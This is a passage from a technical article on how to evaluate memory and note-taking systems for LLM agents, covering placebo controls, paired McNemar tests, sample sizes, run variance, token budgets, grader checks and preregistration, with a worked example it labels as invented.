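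These results conflict less with the ARC-AGI experiment than they first appear to. Adding notes without seeing or editing the old ones was the best of the note-writing procedures in the table above, and it is close to what Shen and colleagues did. The harm seems to come mainly from revising notes repeatedly, and much less from distilling an experience once. The studies still disagree about WebShop. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty*, an agent with notes from Agent Workflow Memory succeeded on 64% of WebShop tasks when the notes came from eight attempts. When they came from 128, it succeeded on 20%, the same as without memory, while performance with raw records remained good.

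Shen and colleagues also found that a medium-sized collection of lessons did better than the full one. They reduced the collection by grouping similar lessons and keeping one from each group. They suggest that near-duplicates crowd out other useful strategies.

They also compared relevant lessons with random ones, though not by success. Their measure was information gain:

gain = H(output without the lessons) − H(output with the lessons)

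H is entropy, which is high when the model's output is hard to predict. On mathematics problems, relevant lessons produced an average gain of 172.2 and random lessons 97.2. Random lessons therefore reduced uncertainty 56% as much as relevant ones, which looks like a substantial presence effect. However, more predictable output isn't necessarily more accurate, and the main comparisons of success used a baseline with no context.

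### Lessons linked to their evidence

If a lesson may be wrong, an agent could check it against the attempt it came from. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) presents WikiTrace, a system built for this purpose. The agent reads all the lessons at the start, and each lesson links to a summary of its source attempt and to the full record. The prompt includes an instruction to follow the links when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another or comes from a failure.

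In one ALFWorld task, the agent has to look at a vase under a desk lamp. ExpeL had written a lesson that such a task ends once the object is beside the lit lamp. An agent that followed it turned on the lamp, declared the task done and failed. The lesson contradicts the record it was based on, in which the lamp was on from the fourth turn with a pencil beside it, but the task ended only when the agent picked up the pencil on the eighth.

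Over eight sets of tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with WikiTrace. Lee and colleagues also separated the tasks where notes helped from those where they hurt. Regression, the failure rate on tasks that the agent had solved in most of its runs without memory, was 6.5% with the lessons alone and 4.5% with WikiTrace. Rerunning the agent without memory, a check that few studies include, gave 9.7%, so chance alone could account for all the failures that the notes seemed to cause.

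A control with the same lessons is a much better comparison than one with no notes, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the evidence. WikiTrace's prompt also tells the agent when to question a lesson, and the control prompt doesn't. In the three simulated text worlds, agents with WikiTrace did 0.6 to 12.4 points better than the control even in runs where they never opened a source. They also reported using fewer lessons in those runs. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the advice about when to question a lesson. Giving agents the same instructions with links to the wrong records would test this, but the study didn't include this control.

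The records seem to help when something has gone wrong. When an agent's action failed and it then opened a source to look for a specific fact, it scored 17.3 points above the control on the same tasks. The lead was 3.4 points for routine checks. The agents decided when to look, so these groups of runs may differ in other ways.

### When the notes arrive

Chen and colleagues kept REM's short document in the prompt and varied only when the agent saw the longer record of the earlier repair.

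| When the agent saw the longer record | Bugs fixed (%) |
|---|---|
| Never | 26.9 |
| From its first edit to the code | 25.3 |
| After a failed test, and from then on | 24.9 |
| After a failed test, for one turn only | 27.6 |

Showing the record briefly did best, but it beat never showing it by only 0.7 points, and no policy was statistically significantly different from the best one (the smallest p-value is 0.08). The record's main effect may be the harm it does when it stays in the prompt. No version replaced the record with irrelevant text of the same length, so the harm could come from its content or its length.

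Zhao and colleagues compared letting agents ask for notes with supplying notes once at the start or at every step. Notes on request worked best in nearly all settings. When Qwen3-4B was trained on ALFWorld with reinforcement learning under each policy, the version that asked for notes scored 5.3 points higher than the one given notes at the start and 8.0 points higher than the one given them at every step. All three versions scored higher than one trained without notes.

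In ALFWorld, the agents asked mostly at the first step, and sometimes again after repeatedly failing to find an object. Their requests tended to come when the next words were hard to predict, which suggests they asked when uncertain. The study had no placebo text.

Good timing can't explain all of the advantage of giving notes on request, because some models hardly ever requested them. GPT-5.2 received almost no notes this way, so any improvement over notes at the start must have come from leaving the notes out or from the different instructions.

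## How should a test of notes be planned, run and read?

Suppose a coding agent has worked through 100 practice bugs and written a playbook of 20 lessons, such as "Reproduce the bug before you edit any code." A research team wants to test whether the lessons help and has 200 other bug-fixing tasks to use. This example and its results are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, but the published studies mentioned alongside them are real.

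### The claim and the tasks

The team claims that the agent succeeds more often on new tasks with these 20 lessons than with irrelevant notes of the same length. "The playbook works" would be too vague to test. This content claim covers only this playbook, not others that the same agent might write. The team also decides that a gain of less than five percentage points would not justify the longer prompt.

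The 200 tasks have to be separate from the practice tasks, because the lessons may contain parts of the old solutions. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) reports a test of ReasoningBank on WebArena's forum with an agent running Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The agent recovered 11.1% of the tasks it learned from, but its success on held-out tasks fell from 55.6% to 48.1%. Those percentages fit a fall from 15 to 13 tasks out of 27, so the drop could be chance. Still, a test on the practice tasks alone would have shown only the improvement.

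The playbook must also stay fixed during the test. In *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026), for example, agents built their memories on 200 ALFWorld tasks, then could read but not change those memories on 402 others. A team that wants to pick the best of several playbooks needs a third set of tasks for that choice, as Pham and colleagues had. If the team uses the test tasks to pick a playbook, part of its score will be due to luck.

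### The arms

Each arm of the test is a version of the prompt that the agent receives on all 200 tasks. The team uses five.

| Arm | What the agent reads | Tasks passed out of 200 | Pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notes | The task alone | 106 | 53 |
| Real notes | The 20 lessons | 124 | 62 |
| Placebo | 20 tips on office supplies, equal in length | 110 | 55 |
| Reversed advice | The 20 lessons with their advice turned around | 98 | 49 |
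| Note known to work | A hint that raised scores on similar tasks in an earlier test | 138 | 69 |

The last arm is a positive control. Without it, finding no difference could mean either that the lessons are useless or that the agent never reads its notes.

Everything except the notes has to be the same in every arm, which is hard to arrange. *FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026) tested nine models on investment tasks. Curated skills raised the average score from 0.366 to 0.528 on a scale from 0 to 1, excluding one model that always scored zero. But the skills came with scripts that did the calculations, and agents without skills could not run those scripts. The gain therefore combines the effects of the written guidance and the scripts.

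Bek and colleagues propose separating the effects of guidance and tools with four arms: neither, guidance only, tools only, and both. The difference between the arm with both and the arm with tools only is the effect of the guidance when the tools are available. Bek and colleagues also warn that the measured effect of a skill is confounded if agents without it can call the same solvers. This applies to claims about the whole package, including its scripts. Testing a claim about the written advice, as with the coding agent, requires the same tools in every arm.

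### Comparing results task by task

The score was 62% with the real notes and 55% with the placebo. The team compares the two results for each task to judge whether chance could explain the seven-point difference.

| | Passed with placebo | Failed with placebo |
|---|---|---|
| **Passed with real notes** | 102 | 22 |
| **Failed with real notes** | 8 | 68 |

Only the 30 tasks with different results in the two arms, called discordant pairs, give evidence about which arm is better; the other 170 had the same result in both. Of the 30, 22 favour the real notes and 8 favour the placebo, so the difference across all 200 tasks is (22 − 8) / 200 = 7 percentage points.

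McNemar's test asks how surprising that split would be if the content of the notes made no difference. Each of the 30 tasks would then be equally likely to favour either arm, like a fair coin toss. The exact two-sided p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as 22 to 8, in either direction:

p = 2 × [C(30, 22) + C(30, 23) + … + C(30, 30)] / 2³⁰ ≈ 0.016

C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks out of 30. If the two sets of notes were equally good, a result at least this extreme would occur about 1.6% of the time. This p-value is below the usual 5% threshold, but it is not the probability that the notes are useless.

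A common approximation, based on the chi-squared distribution, gives p = 0.011 for the same data. The choice of test can matter when p is close to the 0.05 threshold. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) describes two models that differ by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions, where the approximation gives p = 0.049 and the exact test gives p = 0.054.

If the team ignored the pairing and treated the two arms as separate groups of 200 tasks, the p-value would be about 0.16. Some bugs are much harder than others, and comparing the two arms task by task removes that variation. Across 40 comparisons of models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that an unpaired calculation typically required about twice as many questions as a paired one.

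Pairing requires the same tasks in every arm. In a second experiment by Bek and colleagues, each model attempted 240 tasks without skills and 660 with them. Tasks on company accounts made up 25% of the smaller set and 45% of the larger one, and agents with skills scored lowest on those tasks. The reported gain was 32.5 points, but it would have been about 37 if both arms had used the smaller set's mix of subjects.

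### How many tasks are enough?

The same seven-point difference can be convincing or inconclusive, depending on the number of tasks and on how often the arms disagree.

| Tasks | Passed only with real notes | Passed only with placebo | Difference | 95% interval | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 22 | 8 | 7 | 1.7 to 12.3 | 0.016 |
| 100 | 11 | 4 | 7 | −0.5 to 14.5 | 0.12 |
| 200 | 47 | 33 | 7 | −1.7 to 15.7 | 0.15 |

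With 100 tasks, the arms' results differ on only 15, and an 11-to-4 split is not very unusual for 15 tosses of a fair coin. In the last row, the results differ on 80 tasks, perhaps because the agent is erratic, and the extra noise hides the difference between the arms.

The team can work out before the test how small an effect it could detect. The minimum detectable effect is the true difference that would give a significant result 80% of the time:

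minimum detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × √(d / n)

Here n is the number of tasks and d is the share on which the two arms are likely to disagree. A small pilot can estimate d. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% threshold, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of detection. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), two methods disagreed on 35 of 200 questions, so the minimum detectable effect was 8.3 points.

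For the coding agent, with d = 0.15 and n = 200, the smallest difference the test can reliably detect is 7.7 points. The team was therefore somewhat lucky, since a test of this size would miss a true difference of seven points more than a quarter of the time. To reliably detect the five-point difference it cares about, the team would need about 470 tasks.

Very small pilots can mislead. When İşcan tried the Popper skill on seven problems, it appeared to add 14 points, a difference of one problem. On 163 problems, the gain was 0.6 points.

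### What to repeat

A test should first repeat each attempt at a task, because results can vary between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the model's first 93 tokens were identical. Then one run searched a single file and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and found the right place for the repair.

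By one calculation, with typical variation between runs, detecting a two-point difference takes about nine runs per agent, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36. These figures are for scores on the same 500 tasks, and more runs would not show whether the difference holds for other tasks.

Repeated attempts at one task are not independent tasks. Suppose the team ran every task five times in each arm and got the same result each time. Counting each attempt separately would turn the split of 22 to 8 into 110 to 40, and the p-value would fall from 0.016 to about one in 100 million, even though the team had tested no new tasks. Instead, the team should calculate the pass rate for each task in each arm, subtract one from the other, and analyse the 200 differences.

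*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in results that lies between tasks rather than between attempts at the same task. If this correlation is 0.6, five attempts at each of 200 tasks estimate one arm's score about as precisely as one attempt at each of 294 independent tasks (1,000 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) ≈ 294). The correlation can be even higher for short answers. In Huang's data-science experiment, all three attempts had the same outcome in 93.4% of cases.

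*On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* found that the order of tasks matters whenever an agent writes notes as it goes. The invented playbook is fixed before the test, so the order of the 200 test tasks makes no difference. The order of the 100 practice tasks, however, could have shaped its lessons. If the agent kept adding notes during the test, the team would need to run several complete sequences in different orders and could not treat the results within a sequence as independent.

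Having the agent write the playbook again is the most expensive step, but any claim about the agent's way of writing notes requires it. Suppose the agent writes two more playbooks from the same practice tasks in new orders, and the three playbooks differ from the placebo by +7, +1 and −4 points. The average difference is 1.3 points, with a 95% interval from about −12 to +15. The original playbook may still be useful, but there is no longer good evidence that the procedure produces useful ones.

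A simple formula shows why more tasks can't solve this problem. With P playbooks, T tasks and R runs of each combination, the variance of the estimated effect is roughly

σ²(playbooks) / P + σ²(tasks) / T + σ²(runs) / (P × T × R)

The three σ² terms measure how much the effect varies between playbooks, how much it varies between tasks, and how much noise is left in a single comparison. If the effect varies between playbooks with a standard deviation of five points, a test with three playbooks has a standard error of at least 5 / √3 ≈ 2.9 points, however many tasks it uses.

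### When to use a mixed-effects model

McNemar's test is enough for one playbook and one attempt per task in each arm. With several attempts, the team can average them for each task. A mixed-effects model becomes useful when the results fall into several overlapping groups, for example when three playbooks and four language models all meet the same 200 tasks from ten repositories. It is a regression that estimates the effect of each arm and, at the same time, how much results vary between groups:

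result = average + arm + repository + task + playbook + remaining noise

The arm is a fixed effect because the team wants to compare these particular arms. Repository, task and playbook are random effects because they are samples from a larger set. If the notes help on some tasks and hurt on others, the statistical model also needs a term that lets the effect of the arm vary by task. Three playbooks are too few to estimate the variation between playbooks well.

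Leaving a grouping factor, such as the question, out of the analysis can distort the result. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six language models on 1,497 questions from 14 subjects. A statistical model with a random effect only for subject gave a standard error of 1.57 points for the difference between two language models. Adding a random effect for question reduced it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from a paired test.

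Related tasks can also make a result seem too certain. In simulations by Mandujano Reyes, accounting for groups of similar questions raised the standard error of a single model's score by a factor of about 1.4 to 2.1. Huang's McNemar tests have a similar weakness because they treat 504 pairs of results as independent, although nine model configurations attempted the same 56 tasks. Huang's confidence intervals are more reliable because Huang calculated them from the 56 tasks.

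### Room for improvement

If the agent passed 190 of the 200 tasks without notes, even perfect notes could add only five percentage points. The same ceiling effect limited İşcan's test of Claude. Tasks that the agent can never solve, even with notes, are just as uninformative.

The team can avoid both problems by first running the agent several times without notes on a larger pool of tasks and keeping the tasks it passes only some of the time. The team then has to run the no-notes arm again for the real test, because some tasks will have been selected because of lucky or unlucky attempts, so the pilot scores are not a fair baseline. The result will apply only to tasks of intermediate difficulty.

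### Equal computing budgets

Writing and reading notes takes tokens that an agent without notes could use on the task itself. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four WebArena sites, allowing agents with a memory system 10 steps per task and an agent without memory 15. The table gives averages over three runs with Gemini 3 Flash, and its token counts include every token the memory systems used.

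| Agent | Success (%) | Tokens per task (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| No memory, up to 15 steps | 44.8 | 73.6 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 39.3 | 99.3 |
| Agent Skill Induction, which writes reusable code | 41.0 | 107.3 |
| ReasoningBank | 39.3 | 82.6 |

The agent without memory also had the highest average success with the other two models. But it had a second advantage, because software removed duplicated text from the web pages it read. The budgets were only roughly equal, and no memory system ran with the 15-step limit. The comparison suggests that extra steps can be a better use of tokens than notes, but it doesn't show that the notes had no value.

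Extra attempts can also raise scores without notes. In *Hippo* (2026), an agent without memory succeeded on 64.3% of individual attempts at WebArena tasks, but solved 73.6% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts. To show that its memory helps, a system that tries each task several times should therefore do better than plain retries with the same feedback.

The placebo controls for most of this when the team tests the content claim, because the agent reads equally long notes in both arms. To decide whether to use the playbook at all, the team should also compare an agent that has the real notes with one that has no notes and a larger step limit.

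That comparison should include the tokens used for the practice tasks and for writing the notes. If these total eight million, they add 40,000 tokens per task over 200 tasks, but only 800 over 10,000. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) reports that its system used 4.9 million tokens to build its memory on one set of physics puzzles, while two other memory systems used 10.5 and 12.3 million. For agents that build no memory, the fair comparison is tokens per solved task.

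### Scoring

The scoring rules have to cover attempts that never produce an answer. In the main FinSkillBench experiment, 21% of the 17,820 attempts ran out of turns. Bek and colleagues count these attempts and warn that dropping them would inflate the scores. Suppose the coding agent ran out of time on 40 of 200 tasks and passed 110 of the other 160. Its pass rate would be 55% if the team counted the unfinished tasks as failures, and 69% if it left them out.

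Bek and colleagues list two further faults that can spoil a grader:

- A task that asks for the best portfolio within certain limits may be scored only on whether the agent reports that the limits are met. A portfolio far from the best one could then get a high score.
- A task may give the agent fewer analysts' forecasts than the reference answer used, which makes it impossible to solve.

They also found two errors in their own reference answers before the main run. The answers to the "unconstrained" portfolio problems came from a calculation with constraints, and the code for combining analysts' views overwrote each adjustment with the next. Running known correct solutions through the grader first is a useful precaution. İşcan's software started only if every reference solution passed.

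Automatic tests score a program the same way whichever arm it came from. If the team also wants ratings of code quality, it should hide the arm from the raters, remove references to the notes from the answers, and randomise their order. Model judges need the same precautions. When İşcan had a small model choose the best of its own eight programs, it picked the same position in the list 60% of the time. Its choices passed 25.6% of the time, compared with 26.8% for a random choice. The order was always the same, so İşcan could not tell whether the model favoured the position or the program there.

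A judge can be consistent without being trustworthy. The Claude judge that gave half marks for substance to an answer containing only Popperian labels had an intraclass correlation of 0.959 when it graded the same work again. High agreement with a person can also mislead, because some agreement happens by chance. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes two graders who both pass 85 items, both fail 5 and disagree on 10. They agree on 90% of the items, but each passes 90%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is only (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

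### Fixing the analysis beforehand

Five arms give ten pairs to compare, and the more pairs the team tests, the more likely one is to look significant by luck. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models and tested all six pairs without correcting for multiple comparisons. At least one false difference appeared in 19% of the simulations.

The team therefore names real notes against placebo as its one main comparison before it collects any data. If it had planned four equally important comparisons and used the Bonferroni correction, the threshold would have been 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125, and the p-value of 0.016 would not have been significant. If the team chose its main comparison after seeing the results, it could pick one that was significant only by chance.

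The written plan should also state how many tasks and runs there will be, how unfinished attempts will be treated, what would justify excluding a task or model, and when testing will stop. Adding tasks until the p-value drops below 0.05 makes false positives much more likely. One of İşcan's preregistered predictions was that taking the best of eight attempts would produce a gain of at least 20 points. The gain was 19.51, and İşcan recorded the prediction as not met.

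### Reading the pattern

A p-value above 0.05 does not show that two conditions are equivalent. İşcan treats them as equivalent only if the interval for their difference lies entirely within a margin chosen beforehand, such as five points either way. If the coding agent's 30 discordant tasks had split 15 to 15, the 90% interval usual for this purpose would run from −4.5 to +4.5 points, just inside that margin.

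In the table, "equal" has this stricter meaning. "Behaviour" means a measure chosen in advance, such as how often the agent reproduces a bug before editing the code.

| Pattern of results | Conclusion | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Real notes above both placebo and no notes | The content of this playbook helps on tasks like these | Whether other playbooks help, and whether the agent follows the lessons where they don't fit |
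| Real notes equal to placebo, both above no notes | The gain comes from having notes in the prompt, whatever their advice | Whether other placebos, or a heading alone, have the same effect |
| Real notes equal to no notes, both above placebo | The advice may make up for the harm of extra text, or this placebo may be unusually distracting | Several different placebos and a shorter playbook |
| Behaviour changed, score flat | The notes affect how the agent works, but with no net effect on success | Ceiling effects, costs, and whether gains on some tasks cancel losses on others |
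| Agent follows reversed advice | The agent acts on what the notes recommend, even when it is wrong | Whether it rejects bad advice when the task contains clear evidence against it |
| Real notes, placebo and no notes equal; positive control works | The experiment could detect good advice, and this playbook adds little or nothing on these tasks | Harder tasks or different lessons; effects smaller than the margin remain possible |
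| No arm detectably different, including the positive control | The test cannot show whether the notes are useful | Whether the notes reached the agent, whether the tasks were too easy or too hard, and whether the grader works |
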